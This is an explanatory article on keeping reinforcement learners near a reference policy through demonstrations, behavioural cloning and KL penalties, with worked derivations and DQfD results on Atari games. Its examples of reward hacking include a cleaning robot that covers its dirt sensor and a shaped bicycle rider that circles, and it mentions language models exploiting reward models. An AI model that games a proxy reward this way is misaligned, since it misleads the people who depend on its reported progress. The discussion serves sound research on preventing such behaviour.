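# Anchoring reinforcement learning to a reference policy with demonstrations or KL penalties

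## Background on rewards, reward shaping and reference policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal, the reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Atari games and StarCraft, move robot hands and answer questions in conversation. In many of these projects, engineers gave the program recordings of competent behaviour, gave it a trained model to start from, or penalised it for straying from such a model. All of these methods use a reference policy, a fixed rule of behaviour that training starts from or stays close to.

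### States, actions, policies and returns

Sutton and Barto (2018) define the basic terms in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. A learner, called the agent, interacts over a series of time steps with its environment, which is everything it cannot change at will. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. For a simulated bicycle, the state might include the lean of the frame and the angle of the handlebars, and the actions might be pushes on the handlebars. The problem is a Markov decision process if the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

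A policy, written pi, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state: pi(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Usually it is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters. The agent aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come:

G = R1 + gamma × R2 + gamma² × R3 + …

Here R1 is the next reward, R2 is the one after it, and gamma, the discount rate, is a number from 0 to 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With gamma at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a thousand steps from now adds about 0.00004 to the return. If a task has a natural end, as a game or a ride does, each run from start to finish is called an episode, and designers may set gamma to 1 and add up the rewards.

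Many algorithms also estimate a value function, which gives the expected return from a state under a given policy, or an action-value function, which gives the expected return after a given action in that state. An agent with accurate action values can act without planning by choosing the action with the highest value.

### Why sparse rewards make learning slow

A reward is sparse when the agent rarely receives it. In chess, for example, the reward is usually plus one for a win, minus one for a loss, and zero for a draw and for every position before the end. Sparse rewards are easy to specify, because the designer only has to recognise success, but they are hard to learn from. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, and until it happens to succeed, every attempt gets the same score, so the agent has no grounds for preferring one attempt to another. If success requires twenty correct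 choices in a row between two options, a random policy succeeds about once in a million attempts. Even after the first success, the agent must still work out which of its many actions led to it.

A reward on every step does not by itself solve this. In the mountain car problem, a standard test, a car with a weak engine must climb a steep hill, which it can only do by first backing up the opposite slope to gather speed. It loses a point for every step before it arrives. All failures therefore get the same score, and the car has no information about where the goal is until it first gets there.

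### Reward shaping and the bicycle that rode in circles

The obvious remedy is reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate behaviour to make a task easier to learn. Training then maximises a proxy reward, which stands in for the designers' true objective, and the agent may find ways to raise the proxy without serving that objective.

A well-known example of reward shaping comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which a simulated rider had to balance a bicycle and then steer it to a goal 1,000 metres away. Balancing alone was hard to learn. Randløv and Alstrøm counted it as learned when the rider stayed up for 1,000 seconds, and their learning curves run over thousands of trials. One version of the reward function rewarded the rider for getting closer to the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it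 learned to ride in circles.

An example with round numbers, not Randløv and Alstrøm's, shows why. Suppose the reward is one point per metre gained towards the goal and zero per metre lost. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points, and then the ride ends. A rider circling a loop 40 metres across gains 40 metres on one side and loses them on the other, which earns 40 points a lap. After 25 laps it has matched the straight ride, and after 26 it is ahead. A learner that discounts the future heavily would still do better to ride straight, because that earns points faster. But riding in a steady circle is also physically stable, so a learner that can barely balance finds it early and has reason to keep doing it.

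If the reward had subtracted as much for each metre lost as it added for each metre gained, each lap would have netted zero. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) generalises this fix. It proves that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged when the added reward is a (discounted) difference of some function of the states, and it traces several well-known shaping bugs to rewards that lack this form.

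Even adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy. Suppose an agent in a maze loses one point per step until it escapes. If we add two points to every reward, the agent gains one point per step, and the best policy is never to leave. In a task without an end, the same addition would not change the best policy, because every policy would collect it equally. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* covers this difference.

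"Shaping" can also mean training on an easy version of a task before harder ones, a sense Randløv and Alstrøm borrowed from behavioural psychology. Their rider learned balance before navigation. This kind of staging leaves the final reward unchanged, and it is still used. The bicycle itself is no longer a hard problem. Cook complained that a reinforcement learner had needed 1,700 practice rides and still could not ride in a straight line, and in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* (2004) he presented a network of two neurons that rides in any chosen direction. In *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024), a learner trained in stages follows full circles, slaloms and lane changes at speeds between 2 and 7 metres per second. Cook's network shows that the rule for riding a bicycle can be very simple, even though finding it from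 reward takes many falls.

### What to achieve and how to achieve it

A rule of thumb from cases like these is that a reward should specify, in Sutton and Barto's words in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In their chess example, a designer should reward the program only for winning, because a program that earns points for taking pieces might find a way to take them and still lose the game.

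The rule is hard to apply. For a robot arm that picks up objects, the same chapter suggests a reward of one point per object placed, minus a small penalty for jerky movement. The penalty is part of the goal if jerky movement wears out the motors, but if the designer only believes that smooth arms place more objects, it is a hint about how to reach the goal and belongs outside the reward. Most practical reward functions contain both kinds of term, and the formula alone doesn't show which is which.

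For a hard task, a reward that follows the rule is usually sparse, so learning is slow. The designer often knows a good deal about how to do the task, but the rule forbids putting that knowledge in the reward. Sutton and Barto suggest in a footnote that the initial policy or initial value function is a better place for it. In *Learning From Demonstration*, Schaal had already observed that learning from scratch is daunting and that people rarely attempt it, so he studied ways to prepare a learner's value function or policy with examples of the task before practice begins.

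### Demonstrations and behavioural cloning

Demonstrations are recorded states and actions of a human or another agent doing the task. The simplest way to use them is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state, without using reward. The loss for each recorded state-action pair is −ln pi(a|s), where pi(a|s) is the probability the policy gives to the demonstrator's action a in state s. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11. Training lowers the average loss over all recorded pairs.

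Cloning is fast and stable because it is ordinary supervised learning, and it conveys a great deal about how to act without anyone having to put it into words. It also has two weaknesses. A clone copies its demonstrator's mistakes along with the skill, since the loss doesn't measure success. It also learns only about situations in the demonstrations. A rider who never wobbles leaves no example of recovering from a wobble, so a clone that makes one small error may reach states for which it has no guidance, and err again. Reinforcement learning can in principle correct both faults, so engineers often clone first and then train on reward. They then have to decide how much of the clone's behavior to preserve.

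### Measuring distance from a reference policy

To hold a learner near a reference policy, written pi0, one needs a measure of how far apart two policies are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In a single state it is

KL(pi || pi0) = sum over actions a of pi(a|s) × ln( pi(a|s) / pi0(a|s) )

The KL divergence is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies agree exactly and positive otherwise, and it depends on their order.

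Suppose that in some state the reference steers left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, while the learner steers each way half the time. With the learner first:

KL(pi || pi0) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats

With the reference first:

KL(pi0 || pi) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

The gap widens in extreme cases. Suppose the reference turns right once in a thousand times, while the learner still does so half the time. The learner-first divergence rises to 2.76 nats, and it grows without limit as the reference's probability of turning right approaches zero. The reference-first divergence is only 0.69 nats. If the two policies are swapped, so that the reference turns right half the time and the learner once in a thousand, the learner-first divergence becomes the smaller one, at 0.69 nats.

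A penalty on KL(learner || reference) is large when the learner takes actions that the reference rarely takes, but small when the learner keeps to a few of the reference's usual actions. KL(reference || learner) instead mainly penalises the learner for neglecting actions that the reference often takes. Behavioural cloning uses this second kind of penalty. With enough data, lowering the cloning loss amounts to lowering KL(demonstrator || clone), because the two differ only by the demonstrator's entropy, which training cannot change.

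### Four routes into training

A reference policy, or the demonstrations behind it, can enter reinforcement learning in four ways, and many systems combine them.

First, a reference policy can supply the learner's starting parameters. Engineers copy the weights of a cloned or otherwise trained network into the learner and then train on reward. This leaves the reward and the optimal policy unchanged, but the learner starts its search from a different point and reaches successes that random action would almost never find. Nothing afterwards preserves the copied behavior, however, so training may overwrite it.

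Some algorithms store past experience as records of state, action, reward and next state, and learn from samples of these records. Engineers can also add demonstrations to the store and keep them there throughout training, so that examples of success remain available even when the agent performs badly. This works only with algorithms that can learn from actions chosen by a different policy.

A loss-term penalty adds the divergence to the training loss at each state the learner visits:

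loss = reinforcement learning loss + beta × KL between pi and pi0 in that state

The penalty weight, beta, sets how strongly divergence counts against reward. The penalty can use the divergence in either direction, and engineers can lower beta to zero as training goes on.

A reward-term penalty subtracts the divergence from the reward itself. At each step the learner receives

R − beta × ln( pi(a|s) / pi0(a|s) )

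and the average of the logarithm over the learner's own choices is exactly KL(pi || pi0).

The last two formulas look nearly alike, but only the reward-term penalty makes the learner account for future divergence from the reference. Suppose the reference has no preference between turning left and right at a fork. It already acts well after a left turn, but acting well after a right turn requires diverging from it by 3 nats in total. With beta at 0.1, a reward-term penalty lowers the return from turning right by 0.3, so (ignoring discounting) the learner turns right only if doing so earns at least 0.3 more reward. With a loss-term penalty, the learner turns right whenever that earns more reward, because the penalty for later divergence affects its actions only after the turn.

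The reward-term penalty technically breaks Sutton and Barto's rule, because it uses the reward to convey how to act. It also falls outside the guarantee that Ng and colleagues proved, because it depends on the learner's own action probabilities and not just on states, and in general it changes the optimal policy. But a KL divergence is never negative, so on average the penalty never adds to the reward, and a learner can't accumulate reward from it as it could from the bicycle's bonus by riding in circles. The learner can only reduce the penalty, either by imitating the reference or by moving toward situations where imitation sacrifices little reward.

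Whether a reference policy can convey how to act without the distortions of reward shaping is as much an empirical question as a mathematical one. A KL penalty is itself a reward term, so it may introduce distortions of its own. Researchers have tested this on game-playing programs, robot hands and language models, using different methods and penalty weights.

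## What a KL penalty does to the optimal policy

For a single decision, we can work out exactly how a KL penalty changes the best policy. Suppose a learner picks one action a, receives the reward r(a) and stops. With the penalty, it maximises

J(pi) = sum over actions a of pi(a) × r(a) − beta × KL(pi || pi0)

The policy with the highest J is

pi*(a) = pi0(a) × exp( r(a)/beta ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of pi0(a) × exp( r(a)/beta ) over all actions, so the probabilities add up to one. The optimal policy is the reference policy with each action's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

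The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(a) = beta × ln( pi*(a)/pi0(a) ) + beta × ln Z. If we substitute this for r(a) in J, the pi0 terms cancel, leaving

J(pi) = beta × ln Z − beta × KL(pi || pi*)

Only the last term depends on pi. Its divergence is smallest, at zero, when pi = pi*, so J reaches its maximum, beta × ln Z, there. A learner that maximises reward under a penalty for leaving pi0 is therefore also minimising its divergence from pi*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) states this result for language models, treating a whole text as a single action.

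Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another removes Z:

pi*(a)/pi*(b) = pi0(a)/pi0(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b))/beta )

For every beta by which one action's reward exceeds another's, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of choosing the first over the second by e, about 2.7. In a one-step problem, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy. Doubling every reward has the same effect on it as halving beta, so a value of beta means little unless we also know the scale of the rewards.

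Two actions with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, tested this in a toy problem with 100 actions in four blocks, two of which earned a reward. A policy trained with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each sample against others in its group, kept both rewarded blocks at every penalty weight above zero. A policy trained with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer, collapsed onto whichever rewarded block the starting policy slightly favoured, and no KL penalty prevented it. The formula for self-distillation replaces the reward in the exponent with a measure of how much a demonstration raises the probability of an answer, so correct answers that resemble the usual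 demonstrations gain more than those that don't.

### A proxy reward with a loophole

Suppose a cleaning robot gets its reward from a dirt sensor. It can idle, clean, or cover the sensor. The reference policy idles with probability 0.90, cleans with probability 0.09 and covers the sensor with probability 0.01. The proxy reward is 0 for idling, 1 for cleaning and 2 for covering the sensor. The true reward is 1 for cleaning and 0 for the other two actions, so a policy's true value is the probability that it cleans.

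With beta at 1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.90, 0.245 and 0.074. Dividing each of these by their sum, 1.219, gives the optimal policy. The table repeats the calculation for weaker penalties.

| Penalty weight | Idle | Clean (= true value) | Cover the sensor | Average proxy reward | KL(pi* \|\| pi0), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference alone | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 |
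| beta = 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| beta = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| beta = 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 3.67 |

Weakening the penalty helps at first and then does harm. As beta falls in the table, cleaning rises from 0.09 to 0.32 and then drops to 0.14, while the proxy reward keeps rising. An engineer who watched only the proxy would keep lowering beta. Researchers have measured the same rise and fall in language models trained on human feedback.

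Cleaning earns 1 more reward than idling, and covering the sensor earns 1 more than cleaning, so lowering beta multiplies the odds of cleaning over idling and of covering over cleaning by the same factor. As beta falls, the robot's probability of cleaning rises until idling and covering are equally likely, then falls. It peaks at 0.322, with beta at about 0.44.

No penalty weight brings the robot near a policy that always cleans, because beta only sets how far the robot moves from the reference toward the proxy. A better reference helps much more. If the reference covered the sensor only once in ten thousand times, and idled on the other occasions when it now covers it, the best penalty weight would raise the probability of cleaning to about 0.83. The less often the reference exploits the loophole, the better the penalty protects the true objective.

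### The penalty as a shaping reward

The KL penalty splits into two terms:

−beta × KL(pi || pi0) = beta × (average of ln pi0(a|s) under pi) + beta × H(pi)

H(pi) is the entropy of the learner's policy, the average of −ln pi(a|s). It is zero for a policy that always takes the same action and largest for one that chooses evenly among all actions.

The first term is an ordinary shaping reward that adds a fixed number, beta × ln pi0(a|s), to the reward for each action in each state. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the term acts as a penalty, which is smaller for actions the reference takes more often. With beta at 1, the robot's penalty is 0.11 for idling, 2.41 for cleaning and 4.61 for covering the sensor. The other term rewards the learner for varied behaviour.

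With only the likeness bonus, the best policy would always take the single action with the highest r(a) + beta × ln pi0(a). The robot would always idle when beta is above about 0.44 and always cover the sensor when beta is below that, and it would not clean at any beta. With only the entropy bonus, the reference would have no influence, and at beta 1 the robot would cover the sensor two-thirds of the time. The entropy bonus alone has the same effect as a KL penalty with a uniform reference, which gives every action the same probability.

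The two terms make up the reward-term penalty, and the penalty for an action grows as the learner takes it more often. At the optimum with beta at 1, idling, cleaning and covering the sensor all have the same reward after the penalty, 0.198, so the robot gains nothing by shifting probability from one to another. Nothing similar discouraged repetition with the bicycle bonus, because every lap earned the same reward.

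Korbak and colleagues accept that one can rewrite the penalty as a reward in this way, but they think this explains little, because the reward depends on the policy being trained and reinforcement learning itself gives no reason to choose that reward.

### Why potential-based shaping leaves the optimum alone

The theorem of Ng and colleagues covers shaping rewards of one form. The designer assigns a number, the potential Φ(s), to each state, and adds to the reward for a move from s to s'

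F = gamma × Φ(s') − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the discounted sum of these additions is

(gamma × Φ(s1) − Φ(s0)) + gamma × (gamma × Φ(s2) − Φ(s1)) + …

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s0) remains. (If gamma is 1, the designer also has to give the final state a potential of zero.) The learner can't change its starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount. The optimal policy therefore stays optimal, and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

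Shaping can still make learning much faster. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, because the learner then sees at once whether a move was good. In one test by Ng and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid to a goal, and each move goes in the intended direction about 80 per cent of the time. They estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. They also proved the converse, that any added reward that isn't potential-based can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment, so a designer who wants to use one needs to know more about the environment.

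The terms of a KL penalty don't cancel in this way, so they can change the optimal policy. In the robot's table, the best policy under the proxy covers the sensor every time without a penalty, but only 6 per cent of the time at beta 1. Potential-based shaping can still be combined with a KL penalty. It shifts the return of every policy equally, so it doesn't change the optimum of the penalised objective either.

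The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the optimum of any starting reward, including a faulty one. If engineers added a potential to the robot's proxy reward, the robot would still learn to cover the sensor, perhaps sooner. Preserving the optimum is desirable when the reward is right, as with winning at chess. The KL penalty helps when the reward is a proxy with a loophole because it moves the optimum.

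### Turning demonstrations into a potential

A potential on states can express that one position is better than another, but demonstrations also show which action to take. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the potential to pairs of states and actions:

F = gamma × Φ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)

The terms still cancel except for −Φ(s0, a0), which depends on the first action. The learned value of each action is therefore its true value minus its potential. To choose correctly, the agent has to add the potential back when it compares actions.

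Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, used this form to bring demonstrations into training. Their potential for a state and action is high if the demonstrator took that action in a similar state. They find the closest demonstrated state s_d in which the demonstrator took action a, and set

Φ(s, a) = exp( −(distance between s and s_d)² / (2 × sigma) )

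after scaling every state variable to run from 0 to 1. The potential is 1 at a demonstrated state and falls towards 0 further away, and sigma sets how quickly. The demonstrations form ridges in an otherwise flat landscape. Brys and colleagues also used the potential as the starting value of the action-value estimates, so that the agent leans towards demonstrated actions from its first move.

The experiments used Cart Pole, a task of moving a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. The demonstrator was a near-optimal agent that made a random move 5 per cent of the time. With 128 recorded steps, shaping learned much faster than plain reinforcement learning. It also learned faster than HAT, which trains a classifier to imitate the demonstrator and then uses it to guide learning. The classifier alone, a form of behavioural cloning, came close to optimal only with the longest demonstrations,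 which ran up to 4,096 steps. At those lengths it overtook shaping, because a classifier averages out the demonstrator's random moves, while the shaping potential favours every recorded move, including the random ones.

In a version of Super Mario Bros, the demonstration was a single run by a poor player that averaged under 1,000 points. Learning was again much faster with shaping than with plain reinforcement learning. Here the potential set only the starting values, which later experience can overwrite.

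Brys and colleagues argue that flawed demonstrations can't compromise the final policy because the reward still defines the task. This is true of the optimal policy, but the Cart Pole result shows that inconsistent demonstrations can still slow learning, and a run of a thousand episodes may end before the agent reaches that optimum. *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* (2020) replaces the hand-built potential with one that a generative model learns from the demonstrations, so designers no longer have to choose a distance measure.

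### Two decisions in a row

In a task with several steps, the optimal policy has the same form, with an action value Q(s, a) in place of the reward r(a). A reward-term penalty and a loss-term penalty differ in what that value includes.

Suppose a learner can either take a sure reward of 1 and stop, or continue to a second state with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0 and the risky action gives 4. The reference policy takes the safe action with probability 0.99 and the risky action with probability 0.01. Beta is 1 and there is no discounting. Both kinds of learner follow the same policy in the second state. Z is 0.99 + 0.01 × exp(4) = 1.536, so they take the risky action with probability 0.36. Their average reward there is 1.42, and the KL divergence from the reference is 0.99 nats.

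If the KL penalty is part of the reward, the further state is worth 1.42 − 0.99 = 0.43, which equals beta × ln Z. This is less than the sure reward of 1, so the learner prefers the sure reward. If the penalty is a term in the loss instead, the value doesn't include later divergence, so the further state is worth 1.42 and the learner prefers to go on.

If the reference policy gives each option equal probability at the first decision, the reward-term learner continues with probability 0.36 and the loss-term learner with probability 0.60. The loss-term learner earns slightly more reward overall (1.25 versus 1.15) and diverges more from the reference (0.62 versus 0.40 nats).

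The loss-term form works better when the reference is a poor guide in some region and the reward is reliable, because the learner is free to enter that region. The reward-term form is safer when the reward is unreliable in states the reference rarely visits. The two forms are identical in a one-step task.

The difference is easy to lose in code. In Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, a learner controls simulated bodies under a KL penalty towards a planner, which tries out many action sequences in a learned model of the world. Their action values include all later divergence, as in the reward-term form:

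Q(s, a) = average of [ r(s, a) + gamma × ( Q(s', a') − beta × ln( pi(a'|s') / pi0(a'|s') ) ) ]

They point out that the public code of TD-MPC2, an earlier control method, omits the entropy term from its value estimate, although the TD-MPC2 paper reports using an algorithm with that term. In their experiments, intermediate penalty weights beat both no penalty and pure imitation of the planner, and some tasks could be learned only at those weights. Their reference policy improves along with the learner during training, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a fixed reference. Experiments on reasoning models have compared where to place the penalty.

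### The order of the divergence

Everything so far has used KL(pi || pi0), with the learner first. The penalty can also use KL(pi0 || pi), as a cloning loss does, and the optimum is then different:

pi(a) = beta × pi0(a) / ( c − r(a) )

The constant c is larger than the highest reward and is set so that the probabilities add up to one. With the reference policy first in the KL divergence and beta at 1, the cleaning robot idles with probability 0.45, cleans with probability 0.09 and covers the sensor with probability 0.47. With the learner first, it covered the sensor with probability only 0.06. No penalty weight raises the probability of cleaning above about 0.14 when the reference is first.

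With the reference first in the KL divergence, the penalty grows slowly as the learner neglects the reference's usual actions. Halving the time spent idling adds 0.9 × ln 2, or 0.62 nats, and whatever the learner does with the freed time adds nothing more. With the learner first, raising the probability of covering the sensor from 0.01 to 0.47 adds 0.47 × ln 47, or 1.8 nats, from that action alone. A cloning loss corresponds to the reference-first divergence, so adding one to reinforcement learning is a good way to stop a learner forgetting common skills but a weak way to stop it adopting a rare exploit.

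This difference has also caused confusion in practice. Serra-Gomez and colleagues found that an earlier method was described as using one order while its public code used the other, and that the choice noticeably affected performance.

The two orders differ most for actions that the reference never takes. If the learner comes first and pi0(a) is zero, any probability on that action makes the divergence infinite, so the optimal policy never takes it, whatever its reward. Neural networks rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero, but a very small one has nearly the same effect. An action with probability one in a billion needs a reward advantage of 20.7 × beta to become as likely as an action that the reference takes almost always. The penalty therefore blocks both unknown exploits and unknown good ideas. If the reference comes first, the penalty for taking such an action is finite,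 and the learner can adopt it if the reward is high enough.

### Reducing beta to zero

When the learner's policy is the first argument of the KL divergence, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-rewarded action that the reference ever takes as beta approaches zero. If several actions tie, it divides the probability among them in the reference's proportions. In the robot example, the policy covers the sensor every time.

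For language models, Korbak and colleagues call this limit distribution collapse, because a policy that maximises reward alone produces only the highest-scoring text or texts. They argue that this would be a fault even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, since nobody wants a model that gives the single best text every time. Researchers had seen less varied and less fluent output from reward-trained models in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a user who asks for a translation may want only the best one, but they reply that keeping a spread of outputs also lets a model express its uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

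The objection is stronger for games. A chess program should play the best move every time, and a permanent penalty for departing from human play would weaken its play. If the reward is the true objective, it makes sense to lower beta to zero during training, so that the reference guides early exploration without changing the optimum. The reference can still affect the result, because a learner that starts near it may settle on a good strategy nearby and never find a better one far away.

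Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers of language models don't always use an explicit KL penalty, but the policy usually stays close to the base model anyway, because training starts there and rarely runs to convergence. Without a penalty, how close it stays depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps, and no formula like the one above gives the result.

### The penalty as Bayesian inference

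The formula for the optimal policy has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a revised belief, the posterior, is proportional to a prior belief multiplied by the likelihood of the evidence. Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimal policy as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r(a)/beta) as the likelihood.

To make this exact, the derivation sets beta to 1, defines O as the event that an output is "optimal", and assumes that the probability of O given output x is exp(r(x)). A probability can't exceed one, so the rewards must be zero or negative. If the rewards have any upper bound, we can meet this condition by subtracting the bound from all of them, which doesn't change the optimum.

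Subtracting 2 from each of the cleaning robot's rewards gives −2, −1 and 0. The probability of O is then 0.135 for idling, 0.368 for cleaning and 1 for covering the sensor. Multiplying by the reference policy's probabilities gives 0.122, 0.033 and 0.010, which add up to 0.165. Dividing by that total gives 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06, matching the beta = 1 row of the table. Covering the sensor remains unlikely, even though it makes O certain, because its probability under the reference policy is only 0.01.

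Training a network with a KL penalty then becomes variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is hard to compute. For any policy pi,

ln p(O) ≥ average of r under pi − KL(pi || pi0)

The penalised objective on the right-hand side is lower than the left-hand side by exactly KL(pi || pi*), so raising the objective brings the policy closer to the posterior pi*.

Reading the optimal policy as a posterior explains why the penalty takes the form it does and why it preserves the variety of the original model. It also separates the choice of target from the method for reaching it. One can sample from the posterior without training by drawing actions from the reference and accepting each with probability exp(r). In the robot's case, this keeps about one draw in six. For a language model that must never curse, one can choose a target that gives cursing texts zero probability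 and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Reward maximisation without the divergence term leads to collapse. Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a divergence from a target distribution and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to KL-penalised training. They conclude that the penalty accounts for the success. Their evidence comes from language tasks, where variety has value, so it is weaker for games. *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak's 2024 thesis, presents reinforcement learning from human feedback as a special case of matching a target distribution.

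The Bayesian interpretation doesn't justify the reward, because it assumes that the exponentiated reward is a likelihood. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given, while acknowledging that it is a proxy that a language model can exploit. The interpretation also doesn't determine beta. A beta of 0.5 squares the likelihood, which counts the same evidence twice, and a beta of 0.25 counts it four times. In the robot's case, the evidence comes from one faulty sensor, and the weak penalty treats its readings as if four independent sensors had given them.

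Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account offers little guidance on settings such as beta and doesn't explain a pattern that Anthropic researchers reported in 2022. During training on human feedback, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The closed-form optimum does give such a relation when beta is large and the policy stays close to the reference. The gain in reward is then approximately the standard deviation of the reward under the reference multiplied by the square root of twice the divergence. But this result applies to policies that are optimal at some beta, and a network partway through training may not be.

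## Atari games and Q-learning from human demonstrations

Atari 2600 games are a common test for reinforcement learning because they vary widely and have built-in scores. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) gave an agent a short recording of human play in each of 42 games. Their method, DQfD, pre-trains the network on the recordings, keeps them in the replay buffer and adds a loss term that favours the human's actions. The reward still comes from the game score.

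### Learning action values

Q-learning estimates the action values Q(s, a) of the optimal policy. After each step the agent knows the reward r and the next state s', and it moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + gamma × (highest Q(s', a') over all actions a')

In Q-learning, each value estimate depends on the estimates one step later. The target doesn't depend on who chose the action, so both a human's records and the agent's own can train the estimates.

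DQN, the deep Q-network that DeepMind researchers introduced for Atari, is a neural network that takes in recent screen images and estimates the value of each possible action. It trains on samples from a replay memory of its past steps, and it computes the targets with an older copy of itself so that they don't shift at every update. The baseline in the DQfD experiments was DQN with two refinements and no demonstrations. The first refinement, double Q-learning, reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate values by using the current network to pick the best next action and the older copy to estimate that action's value. The second, prioritised replay, samples a step more often if its last prediction error was large.

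### Training on demonstrations alone

A human played each game between three and twelve times, which gave between 5,574 transitions (Road Runner) and 75,472 (Q-Bert). A transition is one step of play and covers four frames, so these recordings last roughly 6 to 84 minutes. Before the agent played at all, it made 750,000 training updates on them. Each update lowers the sum of four losses:

- The one-step loss is the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target above.
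- The ten-step loss uses the next ten rewards before it relies on an estimate, so a reward late in a recording reaches earlier states sooner.
- The large-margin loss favours the demonstrator's action.
- A penalty on the size of the network's weights, with a coefficient of 0.00001, limits overfitting to the small dataset. The other three losses have a weight of 1.

If a_E is the demonstrator's action, the large-margin loss is

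J_E = max over actions a of [ Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a) ] − Q(s, a_E)

where the margin l is 0 for the demonstrator's action and 0.8 for every other action. The loss is zero only when the demonstrator's action leads all the others by at least 0.8.

Pretraining needs this term because the demonstrator takes only one action in each recorded state. The other 17 actions keep whatever values the untrained network gives them, and the Q-learning target uses the highest value in the next state. Suppose the demonstrator's action in that state is worth 2, but the network gives an untried action a value of 5. With gamma at 0.99 and no immediate reward, the target for the previous step is 4.95 when it should be 1.98. Further updates spread the error to earlier steps in the recording, and the data can't correct it because the demonstrator never tried the overvalued action.

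With the margin loss, those two values give a loss of 5 + 0.8 − 2 = 3.8. Training lowers the value of the untried action and raises the value of the demonstrator's action until the demonstrator's ranks higher, so the target again uses an action whose consequences were recorded. The margin loss isn't enough by itself either, because it ranks the actions within a state but doesn't connect values from one state to the next, and the agent needs consistent values to keep learning from reward.

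Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, give a related account of why Q-learning fails on demonstrations alone. If the data contain only good play, the learner can't tell whether the demonstrated action was good or whether any action in that state would have been. They propose an update that raises the value of the demonstrated action and lowers the values of actions missing from the demonstrations, and does the reverse when the recorded reward is bad. They object that DQfD's imitation loss makes the agent copy bad demonstrations along with good ones.

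### Demonstrations in the replay memory

After pretraining, the agent plays and adds its own transitions to the replay memory. When the memory is full, new transitions overwrite the agent's oldest ones but never the demonstrations. The margin loss still applies to sampled demonstrations, but not to the agent's own transitions.

Prioritised sampling determines the ratio of demonstrations to the agent's own transitions in training. A transition's priority is the size of its last prediction error plus a constant, which is 1.0 for demonstrations and 0.001 for the agent's transitions. The probability of sampling it is proportional to its priority raised to the power 0.4. A demonstration is therefore about 16 times as likely to be sampled as one of the agent's transitions when both have zero error, but only about 1.3 times as likely when both have an error of 1. In most games, the share of demonstrations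 settled to a near-constant level. In the hardest games, such as Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge, it grew during training, which Hester and colleagues attribute to the agent reaching new screens where the demonstrations became useful.

### Results on 42 games

DQfD scored higher than the baseline over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and on average the baseline needed 83 million steps to catch up. In 39 games, DQfD also beat a network trained only to imitate the human. It beat the best demonstration in 14 games, which the imitation network never did.

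The table gives scores for seven games. Each learner's score is its average over its best 3 million steps, averaged over four training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | Imitation only | Baseline, no demonstrations | DQfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 99,320 | 5,903 | 22,290 | 105,929 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 576 | 0.1 | 4,638 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 43,048 | 154 | 42,457 |
| Pitfall | 47,821 | 183 | 0 | 57 |
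| Road Runner | 20,200 | 8,795 | 51,688 | 50,200 |
| Enduro | 803 | 135 | 2,200 | 1,930 |
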